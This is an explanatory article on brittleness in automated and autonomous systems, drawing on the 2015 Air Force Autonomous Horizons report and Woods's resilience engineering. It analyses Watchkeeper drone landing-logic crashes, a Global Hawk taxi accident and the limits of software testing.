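# Brittleness of autonomous systems: why automation fails in situations its designers did not plan for

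## What brittleness means and how the Air Force described it in 2015

A brittle automated system performs well in the situations its designers planned for, but in other situations it fails or needs a person's help. The name comes from materials. A brittle rod snaps under load with little visible strain, whereas a ductile one bends first. Engineers and psychologists have used the word for rule-based computer programs, cockpit equipment and robots. The problem is more serious in uncrewed aircraft, which fly under remote control, under their own software, or under both in turn, because they have no pilot on board to improvise. The aircraft may fly stored routes for thousands of hours and then encounter a situation for which nobody wrote a suitable response, such as a truck parked across the only runway in range. Such a situation is unplanned, whether or not the designers could have foreseen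 it.

### The 2015 report

In June 2015 the US Air Force's Office of the Chief Scientist named brittleness as one of the main obstacles for autonomous systems in Volume I of *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), which covers teams of people and autonomous software. Mica Endsley, the chief scientist, dated her foreword 1 June. She had left the post by the time the service released the volume on 22 June, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AF releases vision for development of autonomous systems*. The office planned two further volumes, one on the technical problems of machine intelligence and one on cyber security, communications links and the checking of software. Greg Zacharias, chief scientist from 2015 to 2018, wrote the second volume, published in 2019.

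Endsley meant Volume I as guidance for people who build autonomous systems for the Air Force. A notice at the front says that the views are those of the office, which advises the service but does not make decisions for it, and that they do not necessarily reflect official policy. At the time, pilots on the ground flew most of the service's remotely piloted aircraft by hand, from waypoint to waypoint, or through a flight management computer. Endsley wanted much more automation because she expected it to extend the range of operations, speed up urgent ones and cut unnecessary staffing.

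In Section 3.1, on system capabilities, Endsley wrote that automation carries out its programmed actions consistently, reliably and predictably, but that those actions suit only the limited set of situations that the designer envisioned and the developers programmed for. The software also works from a limited set of measurements, because its sensors pick up only part of what surrounds the machine. After detecting an object, the software must still categorise it and relate it to other objects and to the goals of the mission. Endsley judged that engineers had found this especially hard to achieve for objects and events that nobody had designed for.

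She wrote that most automation to date had suffered from brittleness, meaning that it operated "well for the range of situations it is designed and programmed to address" but needed human intervention for all others.

This is partly true by definition, because a conventional program contains only the responses people wrote for it, and a person has to supply any that are missing. The claim that most automation has this weakness badly enough to matter is empirical. Section 3.1 supports it with a general appeal to fifty years of experience with automation and gives no count of systems or failures. The claim is therefore best read as the judgement of a specialist, since Endsley had published on the supervision of automation since at least 1995.

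According to Endsley, people make up the shortfall because they keep the overall mission in mind, judge the context and adapt to novel situations by recognising patterns and reasoning from analogy. They are worse than machines at processing large volumes of data and at staying attentive for long periods. Endsley separately discussed their difficulty in stepping in after watching for a long time.

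She expected the need for human intervention to decline as autonomy improved. She also expected some of it to remain for the foreseeable future, for three reasons:

- More complex hardware has more opportunities to fail.
- More complex software has more room for bugs and vulnerabilities.
- In an adversarial environment the system will meet situations that its original designers never considered.

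These reasons weigh against trying to fix brittleness by adding more cases. Covering more situations requires more sensors, modes and code, and the added complexity makes hardware failures and bugs more likely. Endsley also noted that people find more complex systems harder to understand and predict, so designers add communications links that let a person intervene, and these links give attackers a new way in.

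Users, as well as enemies, create situations that designers did not consider. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, describes how forces often first learned to use autonomous systems in combat and put many of them to uses the developers had not anticipated. The board admired this ingenuity, but it meant that the systems were working outside the conditions their designers had in mind.

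### Automation and autonomy

Endsley distinguished automation from autonomy, though the distinction is less firm than it looks. Under a definition she credited to the Defense Science Board, an automated system functions with little or no operator involvement, but its performance is "limited to the specific actions it has been designed to do". In the U.S. Air Force report, autonomy uses additional sensors and more complex software to achieve higher levels of automated behaviour over a broader range of conditions. She added a stronger requirement, from a 2013 Air Force Research Laboratory strategy, that an autonomous system be able to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated in the design.

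That is the ability most automation lacks (section 3.1). Under the stronger requirement, a system is autonomous only if it has at least partly overcome brittleness, so the word describes a goal. Yet Endsley also wrote that autonomy can be considered "well-designed and highly capable automation", which makes it a matter of degree. An aircraft could then be both autonomous and brittle if it handled more situations than its predecessors but failed in the rest.

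Three years earlier, the Defense Science Board had described autonomy more modestly, as a capability that makes a particular action of a system automatic or, "within programmed boundaries", self-governing. It held that designers fix how independent an uncrewed vehicle is. The board also said the military services were wasting significant time and money on trying to define autonomy.

The difference between automation and autonomy is easier to work with as one of degree. Automation performs the specific actions its designers gave it. Autonomy is automation that pursues a goal over a wider range of conditions, ideally including some that the designers did not foresee. Judging how close an aircraft comes to that ideal requires tests and accident records, not just a manufacturer's description of it as "autonomous". Remote control is a separate property, and Endsley pointed out that both remotely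 controlled and crewed vehicles may have a great deal of automation or almost none.

### From expert systems to resilience engineering

Computer scientists had been using the word "brittleness" for about thirty years by 2015. In the 1980s they built expert systems, programs that encoded a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. Such a program could do well inside its subject and give an absurd answer to a question slightly outside it. Douglas Lenat thought these programs lacked common sense. His Cyc project, which he presented in the mid-1980s as a way to overcome brittleness, set out to write down the everyday knowledge that the specialists' rules left out. John Holland's "Escaping Brittleness" (1986) proposed general-purpose learning algorithms with which a rule-based program could revise its own rules.

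Both men looked for a solution inside the program, while David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who studies how people work with automation, looked at the machine and its operators together. Woods (2015), in *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems*, a set of slides on 35 years of such research, listed "Brittle Machines" among the findings. He explained that machines are literal-minded, in that they act on a model of the world but cannot check whether it fits the world they are in. When it does not fit, the automation does what would be right in a different world, and a person has to notice the mismatch and correct it. Woods traced the contrast between literal-minded machines and context-sensitive people to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who drew it in 1950.

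Woods also sat on the task force that wrote the Defense Science Board report, which describes brittleness as a consequence of optimisation. An algorithm is optimal only for situations its designers have understood or modelled completely, and tuning a system to those situations can leave it less able to adapt to surprises. A planning program that saves computation by relying on expectations may keep following a plan that no longer fits, because the same expectations prevent it from detecting that the situation has changed. The board's warning signs included occasional surprising breakdowns and staffing or training costs higher than the programme had promised. Its example was the growth in demand for uncrewed patrols, from an expected 20 orbits to 85 flown around the clock, after which it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol. This shows demand exceeding capacity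 more clearly than it shows software failing at the limits of its competence, though it does illustrate that brittleness can lead to higher staffing costs.

*Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018), which Woods wrote for a 2016 guide from the International Risk Governance Center, defines brittleness as a rapid fall-off or collapse of performance when events push a system past its boundaries for handling disturbance and variation. Every system has such boundaries because its resources are finite and its environment varies. The boundary is a transition zone that may be crisp or blurred, fixed or moving, well modelled or misunderstood, and brittleness describes how performance changes as the system crosses it. Woods himself drew the comparison with materials under stress.

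Woods called the opposite of brittleness graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch performance past the boundary by bringing in new resources, responses and priorities. One of his cases is a hospital emergency room that reorganises itself after a mass-casualty event. *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering*, Woods's paper on the competing uses of the word "resilience", distinguishes this from robustness, the ability to absorb a greater range of disrupting events. The distinction matters for design because an engineer who teaches an aircraft to land in stronger crosswinds has moved the boundary outwards, but the aircraft may fail just as badly as before once the wind exceeds the new limit.

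Woods also argued that systems are in general more brittle than the people responsible for them realise, because staff at all levels anticipate trouble and fill the gaps, and the smooth results hide how much they do this. If so, a good record may make a system look more robust than it is. His evidence consists of case studies, many of them from hospitals, along with the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. These show that the pattern occurs, but not how common it is, and applying the claim to uncrewed aircraft relies on an analogy, though a plausible one.

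### Stopping safely and collapsing

Endsley's and Woods's definitions differ on whether a system that stops safely at its limit is brittle. In an invented example, two delivery drones fly into fog that neither was designed to handle. Drone A's software detects that its camera images have become useless, lands the aircraft in an empty field and alerts an operator. Drone B flies on from its last estimate of position and hits a mast. Both drones are brittle by Endsley's definition, because both needed a person once they had left the planned range. Only drone B is clearly brittle by Woods's definition, because drone A's scope is narrow but its performance did not collapse.

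Woods's verdict depends on what counts as performance and where the system ends. If performance means parcels delivered, drone A's fell to zero as abruptly as drone B's. If the system includes the operator, who sends a van for the parcel, then a person extended its performance past the boundary. *Dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021), a post on the software operations blog *Surfing Complexity*, makes the same observation about computing. When a failure is completely new, the operators must work out what to do as it happens, and if they succeed, the system as a whole handles trouble that nobody designed it for.

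If the fog covered a whole city, two hundred drones of type A might land safely within ten minutes, but the operators could not deal with two hundred alerts, and the grounded aircraft would begin to block roads. Woods calls this condition saturation, meaning that responding to current demands has used up all the capacity, leaving none for the next event. He also offered a second, more practical definition of brittleness as too little graceful extensibility to manage the risk of saturation. By that definition, the delivery service is brittle even though none of its aircraft crashed.

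A judgement about brittleness has to cover both how many situations a system can handle and what happens in the first one it cannot. Endsley's wording includes both without separating them. Aircraft are lost when a system reaches the limit of what it can handle, and Woods concentrated on what happens at that point.

### Broken parts, bugs and attacks

A brittle failure can occur even when every part is sound and every line of code is correct. In his slides, Woods listed developers' standard replies to complaints about automation, and the first, "System performed as designed," is often accurate after a brittle failure. Many failures of automated aircraft are not brittle. An actuator that cracks in ordinary flight has fallen short of its specification. The designers knew what it should do, and better inspection or a spare will deal with the problem. A software bug is similar, because the code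 does not do what its programmers intended in a situation they planned for.

Malfunction and brittleness can occur together when a broken part produces a situation the designers did not plan for. Suppose they planned for the loss of one airspeed sensor, but ice blocks all three at once. The ice explains the bad readings, and brittleness explains why the software had no sensible way to keep flying. Endsley's list of reasons does not separate the two. It includes failed hardware and faulty code, which are departures from the design, along with adversaries who create situations nobody considered, in which a system can work as designed and still fail.

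A deliberate attack also differs from brittleness because it requires intent, while brittleness is a property of the system. An attacker who plants malware or seizes the radio link can bring down an aircraft in ordinary conditions. An attacker can also exploit brittleness, without touching the software, by setting out decoys unlike anything the designers considered. Endsley's point about adversarial environments concerns this second kind of attack, and she discussed malware and cyber-attack in a separate section.

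### The design envelope

All of these distinctions assume that a system was built for some conditions and not others. The conditions it was built for are its design envelope, an idea that is oldest in aeronautics. An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and load factors (the lift on the wings divided by the aircraft's weight) within which it can fly safely. The wing stalls if the aircraft flies too slowly, and flying too fast or turning too sharply may damage the structure. Engineers draw these limits on a chart, and test pilots approach them in small steps.

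Makers of automated cars use a related idea, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a driving system is meant to work. These conditions include types of road, speeds, weather, light, and sometimes a mapped district of one city. A company might specify motorways in daylight without snow. Such limits are harder to enforce than a flight envelope because instruments measure airspeed and load continuously, while a person or the system has to judge whether sleet counts as snow.

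Boy (2020), in *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years*, describes the same kind of region for procedures and automation together and calls it the validity space. Everything runs smoothly inside this space, but outside it the rigidity of both "rapidly leads to instability", and people have to solve problems with whatever knowledge and support they have. Boy gives one example without any machines, in which a postman delivers letters in one neighbourhood, seven hours a day, five days a week. Those limits are the postman's context of validity. When most of the other postmen go on strike, the task is still "delivering letters", but the hours lengthen and the district grows until the postman can't do the job without helpers, whom the postman must also train and supervise.

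Written limits cover only part of a design envelope. The rest is made up of conditions the designers took for granted, such as that the runway in the database still exists, that nobody will swap the payload for a heavier one, and that the ground station has electricity. An aircraft can therefore be well within its speed and load limits but far outside its design envelope. The envelope can also shift when nobody has altered the system. In the Increment interview *Dr. David D. Woods*, Woods described a system's boundaries as moving because the world keeps changing, which changes how well the system's capabilities match it.

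Endsley advised the U.S. Air Force to train airmen and autonomous systems together inside and outside the "nominal design envelope", so that the airmen would learn the system's limits and the behaviour that signals they are near. This is sensible for limits that somebody has written down, but instructors don't know which exercises would test assumptions that nobody noticed making.

### A simple model of failure

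A little arithmetic shows why rare departures from the envelope can dominate the accident record. Call a mission a failure if it ends in the loss of the aircraft or in serious harm, so that a flight cut short by a safe landing does not count. Every mission then either stays inside the design envelope or leaves it, and the chance of failure is

failure = (1 − q)e + q[d(1 − f) + (1 − d)(1 − u)]

The part before the plus sign covers missions that stay inside the conditions the designers planned for. In the square brackets, d(1 − f) covers the case in which the software or an operator notices the departure but the response fails, and (1 − d)(1 − u) covers the case in which neither notices and the mission fails. The values below are invented for two imaginary aircraft.

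| Symbol | Meaning | Broad aircraft | Narrow aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | share of missions that leave the envelope | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| e | failure rate inside the envelope | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| d | chance that software or an operator notices the departure | 0.8 | 0.999 |
| f | chance that the fallback or human takeover then works | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| u | chance of coming through when nobody notices | 0.3 | 0.3 |
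| | failures per 100,000 missions | about 23 | about 18 |

If the broad aircraft flies 100,000 missions, about 99,900 stay inside the envelope, and about one of those fails. The other 100 leave the envelope. In 80 of these, someone or something notices, and the fallback or takeover fails in 8. In the remaining 20, nobody notices, and 14 fail. About 22 of the 23 failures therefore come from the 0.1% of missions that leave the envelope. An engineer who measured reliability only on planned missions would get a failure rate about 23 times lower than the true one.

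Perfect reliability inside the envelope would reduce losses only from 23 aircraft to 22. On its own, a fallback that always worked would reduce them to 15, raising the chance of noticing from 0.8 to 0.95 would reduce them to 14, and halving the share of missions that leave the envelope would reduce them to 12. Noticing helps only if f is greater than u, meaning that the planned response does better than carrying on regardless. If the planned response does worse, noticing the trouble makes the aircraft less safe.

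The formula is cruder than the formal measure of brittleness that the Defense Science Board asked for in 2012. It assumes a sharp boundary where Woods described a transition zone, and it uses the same value of u for a light drizzle and a volcanic ash cloud. It also leaves out false alarms. If a monitor wrongly triggered the fallback on one ordinary mission in a thousand, and the fallback failed as often there as elsewhere, the broad aircraft would have about ten more losses per 100,000 missions. The hardest number to obtain is q, because nobody can count departures from an envelope whose edges are partly unknown, and because an enemy will try to raise q.

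The narrow aircraft shows the difference between limited scope and collapse. It leaves its design envelope on 10,000 missions in 100,000, compared with 100 for the broad aircraft, so it is plainly the more brittle of the two by Endsley's definition. But it almost always detects the departure and almost always has a response that works. Once outside the envelope, it fails about once in 600 missions, while the broad aircraft fails more than once in five. This makes the narrow aircraft much less brittle by Woods's definition and slightly less likely to crash overall.

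## How designers' assumptions become the limits of the control software

Designers' assumptions become rules in an aircraft's control software. Engineers usually divide a flight into modes, such as taxi, climb and approach, each with particular goals and sensors. Written conditions determine when the software may move from one mode to the next. Many of these conditions depend on a threshold that a measurement has to pass, or on a timer that limits how long something may take. Other values, such as the speed for each leg of a route, come from a mission plan that people prepare and store before the flight.

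Each threshold in the control software rests on an assumption about the world that the code does not state. If the software prepares for touchdown when an altimeter reads less than a metre, its designers assumed that only the ground gives such a reading. If it abandons a landing after three seconds without contact, they assumed that a good landing never takes longer. Because the software cannot check these assumptions, it can follow every rule and still act at the wrong moment, like the machines Woods calls literal-minded.

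### How Watchkeeper lands

The British Army's Watchkeeper is a surveillance aircraft with a wingspan of about 11 metres and a maximum mass of 500 kg. Thales UK developed it under a contract awarded in 2005, and Elbit Systems was responsible for the air vehicle. The aircraft takes off and lands automatically. A crew in a ground control station can order it to land, abandon a landing or cut its engine, but only the onboard computer moves the control surfaces.

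Investigators described the landing rules in unusual detail in the Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), after the aircraft numbered WK006 crashed in November 2015. A normal landing passes through six states:

Standby → Intercept → Approach → Semi-flare → Ground Contact → Free Roll

| State | Condition for entering it | What the aircraft does |
|---|---|---|
| Standby | Flying the route back to the airfield | Holds about 65 knots |
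| Intercept | Reaches the Connect Point, the last waypoint of the route | Lowers its flaps, slows to about 55 knots, switches on two laser altimeters and moves towards a 3-degree glide path |
| Approach | Is within the limits of the glide path | Descends towards the runway |
| Semi-flare | Is 7 metres above the runway | Reduces the descent angle to 1.5 degrees and lines its nose up with the runway |
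| Ground Contact | The computer has recorded that the aircraft is on the ground | Pushes its nose down so that the nose wheel can steer, and idles the engine |
| Free Roll | One second has passed since Ground Contact | Rolls until its hook catches a cable across the runway |

If the computer or the crew aborts the landing between the Connect Point and Free Roll, the aircraft switches to its take-off mode and climbs away for another attempt.

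The logic depends on detecting when the wheels have touched the ground. The Hermes 450, from which Watchkeeper was developed, and a Watchkeeper prototype both had a mechanical switch on the main landing gear. Some of the Hermes switches had failed, and the Army wanted an aircraft that could use rough strips, where damage was more likely. Thales therefore preferred to infer contact from the aircraft's motion. Watchkeeper kept a switch on the nose gear to prevent the high-powered laser and the radar from operating on the ground, but the computer did not use it to determine whether the aircraft had landed.

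It used these rules instead:

1. A detection window opens when the laser altimeters read less than 1 metre for a tenth of a second.
2. Inside the window, the computer registers a touch if D − P stays above 7 for a tenth of a second. D is roughly the vertical acceleration, in metres per second squared, beyond what the aircraft feels in steady flight. It is positive when the aircraft feels heavier and negative when it feels lighter. P is the pitch rate in degrees per second, which is negative when the nose is dropping.
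3. If the aircraft then feels slightly lighter than normal, the computer registers a bounce, which it calls Air Jump.
4. The bounce ends when D exceeds 0.9 for a tenth of a second, and the computer records that the aircraft is on the ground.
5. If the aircraft has not reached Free Roll 2.8 seconds after the first low altimeter reading, the computer aborts the landing.

The second rule describes a typical landing, in which the main wheels strike the runway and the nose drops. If the impact gives a D of 4 while the nose falls at 4 degrees per second, D − P is 4 − (−4) = 8, and the computer registers a touch. But a fast enough nose-down movement can pass the test without any impact. With the nose falling at 12 degrees per second, D needs only to exceed −5, so the computer can register a touch when the aircraft's apparent weight is about half normal. The designers relied on the window to keep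 the test switched off until the last metre.

### A touchdown recorded at 100 metres

On 2 November 2015 an Army crew flew WK006 from Boscombe Down in Wiltshire so that two recently qualified operators could practise. Visibility was 150 metres at take-off. When the aircraft returned in the afternoon, the cloud base was below 100 feet (30 metres) and the ground radar that normally guides the landing was out of order. The crew had to rely on the GPS landing system, which was accepted practice.

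The problem began at the Connect Point, about 110 metres above the ground, where the computer switched on the laser altimeters. Their effective range is 30 metres according to Watchkeeper's technical manual and 50 metres according to the manufacturer, so a true reading was unlikely at that height. But cloud immediately below the aircraft reflected the beams. Both altimeters gave heights of less than a metre, and the detection window opened.

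On the first approach, nothing satisfied the touch test before the timer ran out, so the computer aborted the landing. The crew saw the caution LAND STATUS TIMEOUT and repeated the landing command, hoping the aircraft would resume its approach. Instead, it turned towards the start of the recovery route, and they had to order an abort to send it round again. On the second approach, the computer registered a touch and a bounce near the Connect Point before the timer ended that attempt too.

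Another safeguard would normally have acted sooner. A laser reading of less than a metre at the Connect Point should trigger a ground-proximity abort, but the crew had switched this off before the first approach, as their reference cards prescribed for landing with cloud at that point. Somebody had therefore recognised that cloud produced false proximity warnings, but the procedure dealt only with the warnings, and the same readings could still open the touch window.

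After the second abort, the crew discussed the problem with the officer who had authorised the flight, then selected Master Override. This setting makes the aircraft continue landing despite any automatic abort, although the crew can still abort manually. The final approach lasted 62 seconds from the Connect Point.

| Seconds after Connect Point | Height | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 m | The lasers read 0.34 m and 0.94 m, and the window opens |
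| 1.2 | | The aircraft is pitching down towards the glide path, and the computer registers a touch followed by a bounce |
| 2.8 | | The timer runs out, but Master Override prevents the abort |
| 3.5 | 99 m | The computer records that the aircraft is on the ground |
| 39.5 | 41 m | The computer finds that the laser readings are inconsistent and rejects both instruments |
| 60.3 | 7 m | The aircraft enters Semi-flare, then Ground Contact a twentieth of a second later |
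| 62.0 | 0 m | The aircraft hits the runway 35 degrees nose down |

An ordinary correction caused the false touch. The computer counts a waypoint as reached once the aircraft is within a certain distance of it, and on each approach it counted the Connect Point as reached about 300 metres early. The aircraft was still above its glide path, so it pitched down at up to 12 degrees per second to reach the path. This reduced its apparent weight, which the computer registered under the bounce rule. When the apparent weight rose slightly again, as it would on levelling out, the computer treated this as the end of the bounce.

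For the next 57 seconds the aircraft flew a normal approach with the wrong entry in its memory. The entry had no effect until Semi-flare, when the computer used it to determine whether to begin its post-landing actions. The condition for Ground Contact was already true, so the computer pushed the nose down at once, 7 metres above the runway. The aircraft struck the ground about 100 metres short of its planned touchdown point and slid for 120 metres. Nobody was injured, but the aircraft was beyond economical repair.

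Master Override had also removed a less obvious protection, the resetting of the touch record. Every abort resets this record to "in air", so the false touch on the second approach did no harm. With the aborts suppressed, nothing reset the record on the third. At 41 metres the computer compared the altimeters with each other and with the GPS height and rejected them, but it had no rule for withdrawing what it had already recorded based on their readings.

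Duplicated equipment did not help, because both altimeters were above the same cloud and a spare computer following the same rules would have made the same decision. Investigators compared the recorded flight data with the written specification and found that the specification explained what the computer had done at each step. They named three causes: the cloud, the use of laser height at the Connect Point and the flawed logic.

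The crew's decision still mattered, because the aircraft had taken off with fuel for about 14 hours and had been flying for less than five. In comments published with the findings, the director general of the Defence Safety Authority (2016) noted the panel's view that the crew selected Master Override prematurely, since they could have kept the aircraft in the air, asked for advice or waited for the weather to improve. But he also called the available instructions on weather "woefully inadequate". The technical manual described Watchkeeper as an all-weather aircraft, and the document that cleared it for service contained no limits on cloud or visibility during landing. Since 2013, Thales had restricted its own flights at West Wales Airport when there was cloud at the Connect Point, but the Army crews at Boscombe Down had not heard about this. The crew therefore overrode the safeguards without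 adequate information about what those safeguards were preventing.

### The warning from WK031

WK006 was the second Watchkeeper to crash after registering a false touchdown. The first, WK031, was landing at West Wales Airport on 16 October 2014 when its computer recorded a landing while the aircraft was still 10 to 15 feet up (about 3 to 4.5 metres), as FlightGlobal reported from the official investigation. It pitched nose down and crashed. A gust had caused the motion that the computer used to detect a landing, and the laser altimeters had also given false readings, in this case because of reflections from a wet runway.

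The touch window for WK031 had opened at 20 metres instead of 1 metre. The computer uses this larger window when the crew has selected Master Override and the altimeters are faulty or disagree, because GPS height may be slightly wrong. The larger window was sensible for failed altimeters, but it left much more time for the computer to mistake a gust for a landing. At 55 knots in still air, an aircraft on the planned path takes about 18 seconds to descend from 20 metres, compared with less than two seconds for the last metre.

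The panel investigating WK031 warned about the software, and the Military Aviation Authority issued formal safety advice in February 2015. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for uncrewed aircraft treated the problem as one of capability rather than safety, because it reasoned that any similar crash would probably happen on the runway and put nobody at greater risk. It also thought the weather was unlikely to recur. Thales suggested changing the altimeters, altering or removing touch detection under Master Override, or fitting a physical switch, but none of these was simple. The work stalled because the team was waiting for the inquiry to report and Thales was waiting for instructions. WK006 crashed about nine months before the ministry published the *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016).

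The team's expectation about the weather was irrelevant, because any combination of conditions that satisfied the touch test could cause the failure again. WK031 satisfied the test in a gust over a wet runway, and WK006 satisfied it during a routine descent onto the glide path above a layer of cloud.

### A landing the software missed

On 13 June 2018 WK050 failed in the opposite way at Aberporth in west Wales. Its computer did not register a real touchdown and began a go-around, in which an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away. *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* (Forces News, 2019) reports that the aircraft had landed beyond its planned touchdown point and then hit a tree near a school. The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 212135*, which members of the public can write, places the accident in the initial climb, which is consistent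 with a go-around.

The Ministry of Defence (2019) removed some technical details from the report it released, saying that disclosure would harm a contractor's commercial interests. If engineers had not changed them by 2018, the rules published after WK006 still show how a computer can miss a real landing. If the aircraft settles very gently, D − P may never reach 7. If it floats just above the runway, the timer may run out before the wheels touch or before the computer finishes the remaining steps.

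The timer left little time for the aircraft to float before touching down. On the planned path in still air, the last metre takes about 1.3 seconds. Detecting the touch takes another tenth of a second, and Free Roll begins a second after Ground Contact. The total is about 2.4 seconds, and the timer allows 2.8. The margin is probably somewhat larger than 0.4 seconds, because the altimeters are mounted above the wheels and still show some height at touchdown, but a short float could use it up. WK050's long landing would be consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

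In that situation, the rule for aborting also rests on the false assumption that the aircraft is still flying and needs to climb away. If the aircraft is already on the ground, the rule starts a take-off from wherever it is, which for WK050 was farther along than planned.

| Aircraft | The error | The assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| WK031, 2014 | Registered a landing at 3 to 4.5 metres | Close to the ground, only a touchdown produces this combination of acceleration and pitching |
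| WK006, 2015 | Registered a landing at 99 metres | Only the ground produces a laser reading of less than a metre |
| WK050, 2018 | Did not register a real landing | Every real touchdown produces a clear enough signal in time |

No touch threshold would deal with all three. A higher one would reject more gusts and manoeuvres but miss more gentle landings, and a lower one would do the reverse. A longer timer would give a floating aircraft more time to touch down, but it would also keep the detector active for longer after a false altimeter reading. Independent evidence, such as a working wheel switch or a rule that the laser and GPS heights must agree before the window opens, would reduce both false detections and missed landings. The Defence Safety Authority criticised the absence of such a height comparison at the Connect Point. A switch would bring back the damage that Thales had wanted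 to avoid, so the designers would have to decide what the computer should do when the switch and the motion sensors disagree.

### What the inquiry recommended

After WK006, the panel's main recommendation was to change the landing software so that it could not declare a touchdown, or begin the actions that follow one, while the aircraft was in the air. This left open how the computer would tell whether the aircraft was in the air, which was the original difficulty. The panel also asked for a thorough review of every circumstance in which an airborne Watchkeeper could sense a touch, and for a review of the risks from false altimeter readings.

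The panel also recommended giving crews a full description of the landing logic, advice on planning routes that avoid the sharp descent after the Connect Point, and limits on cloud and visibility based on test evidence. It wanted all references to an "all-weather" system removed from the aircraft's documents and training material. These measures would keep the aircraft away from known triggers and help crews interpret its behaviour, but they would not correct the logic. The Defence Safety Authority reported that the panel believed flying with the existing logic still carried an undefined safety risk.

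The panel had seen the specification and had help from the companies involved, but it never understood the control system well enough to say whether other triggers existed. Two more Watchkeepers crashed in 2017. Janes reported that the accidents revealed shortfalls in the flight-control system and in cold-weather operation. A former head of the authority criticised Thales and the ministry for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works". By August 2019, crashes had wrecked five of the Army's 54 aircraft. That figure covers the whole programme, not just failures in the landing logic.

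### Numbers stored before the flight

A wrong value in a mission plan can cause an accident even if every sensor is accurate. In December 1999 a Global Hawk, a large US Air Force surveillance aircraft that follows a stored plan, left the taxiway at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The plan set an excessive taxi speed, which the aircraft tried to reach.

A value of this kind can get through because it is absurd only in context. A speed far too high for a taxiway may be normal during take-off or climb, so it would pass a check on the number's format or on the aircraft's overall speed range. To reject it, the software would have to identify this leg of the route as a taxiway and apply a separate limit for taxiing. No such check stopped the Global Hawk's command, and the aircraft followed the plan as though it were correct.

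Watchkeeper had checks of this type, and their usefulness depended on what somebody had thought to include. Before sending a flight command, its ground computer checks terrain clearance, compliance with airspace limits and whether the aircraft could glide to an emergency landing site. The onboard computer accepts only valid commands. WK006's recovery route evidently passed these checks, but it brought the aircraft to the Connect Point above the glide path, which led to the sharp descent that triggered the false touch. None of the checks covered this interaction between the route and the landing logic.

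Checking every stored value against its context would still have been worthwhile for the Global Hawk. A taxi-speed limit takes little effort to add and test, and it would catch excessive speeds whatever their source. It would not prevent the aircraft from taxiing at a permitted speed that was too fast for an icy taxiway, unless the designers had also given the software information about ice.

### The loss of the YFQ-42A

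There is much less public evidence about the most recent case. On 6 April 2026, General Atomics lost a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet it is developing to fly alongside the US Air Force's crewed fighters. The company attributes the loss to the autopilot, which it says miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. This explanation is the manufacturer's account of a joint review with the Air Force.

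An autopilot could plausibly mishandle an aircraft if its stored weight or centre of gravity is wrong. It needs the weight to work out how much lift the wings must produce, and therefore what speed and angle to fly at. The centre of gravity, the point at which the aircraft would balance, determines how strongly the aircraft pitches when a control surface moves. If the stored value is too far forward or too far back, the autopilot may move the control surface too much or too little.

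General Atomics has not published enough information to show whether the loss was a case of brittleness. The designers' assumptions may have failed because the autopilot used a formula that worked for every arrangement of fuel and equipment they had considered, but the aircraft flew with one they had not. Alternatively, the load may have been an ordinary one they had planned for, and a programmer made a mistake in the calculation or someone entered a wrong figure. To decide between these explanations, an outside reader would need to know how the aircraft was loaded, where the wrong value came from and whether the same software had calculated the balance correctly for similar loads before.

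### Whether these are simply design errors

An engineer could object that these failures are simply design errors. The Watchkeeper inquiry rightly called the landing logic flawed. The designers used an altimeter beyond its effective range to open the touch window and did not compare its readings with the other height measurements available. The Global Hawk lacked a limit on taxi speed. These errors have recognisable corrections, and calling the aircraft "brittle" could make them sound like an unavoidable property of automation.

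The objection is right about responsibility. Anyone could see, without a theory of brittleness, that an aircraft should not register a landing when its barometer shows it 100 metres up. Thales knew enough in 2013 to avoid cloud at the Connect Point, so it is hard to describe the cloud as unforeseeable. It was unplanned only in the sense that the aircraft had no suitable response to it.

Yet the errors had no visible effect in most conditions. WK006 had flown for almost 82 hours before its last flight, and the authority's director general wrote that the landing system appeared to work as designed in good weather. In clear air the altimeters did not report a false surface at the Connect Point, so the window stayed shut and a sharp descent there was harmless. The mistake became dangerous only when cloud, the early descent and the override coincided, and no one could expect testing to cover every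 such combination.

Programming bugs and mistaken design assumptions can both stay hidden until an unusual input reveals them, but engineers find them in different ways. An engineer can find a bug by comparing the program with its specification. For WK006, that comparison showed that the computer did what the specification required. The mistake was in the specification, which assumed that a low laser reading meant the ground was close and that a particular jolt meant the wheels had touched down. To find a mistake like this, an engineer has to ask what else could make each condition true. The Watchkeeper panel could not say whether gusts and glide-path corrections were the only other causes.

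## Why testing cannot find every missing case

In Section 5.3 of the U.S. Air Force report, Endsley wrote that autonomy software in general has too many states and combinations of states for anyone to test each one. By her account, an engineer could not fly or simulate a landing under every combination of conditions to find the remaining causes. She also expected testers to have difficulty finding where the boundary conditions lie.

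Endsley thought that traditional methods of checking software would fail too, because they rely on requirements tracing, in which engineers match each written requirement to a test that shows the program meets it. WK006 could have passed every such test, since its computer did what the specification required.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose an aircraft's behaviour depends on 30 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether there is cloud below it and whether the crew has selected an override. Each condition doubles the number of combinations, so there are 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. At one test a second, testing them all would take 34 years. A thousand computers could finish in under two weeks, but ten more conditions would raise that to about 35 years.

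Real flights are more complicated because measurements have more than two values and the order of events matters. WK006, for example, crashed because of a false touch recorded nearly a minute earlier. A tester who tried every combination of present conditions but didn't vary earlier events could miss this kind of failure.

The total also overstates the problem, because most of the billion combinations differ in ways that don't affect the outcome. Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used this to argue for combinatorial testing, which covers every combination of values within each small group of factors instead of across all factors at once.

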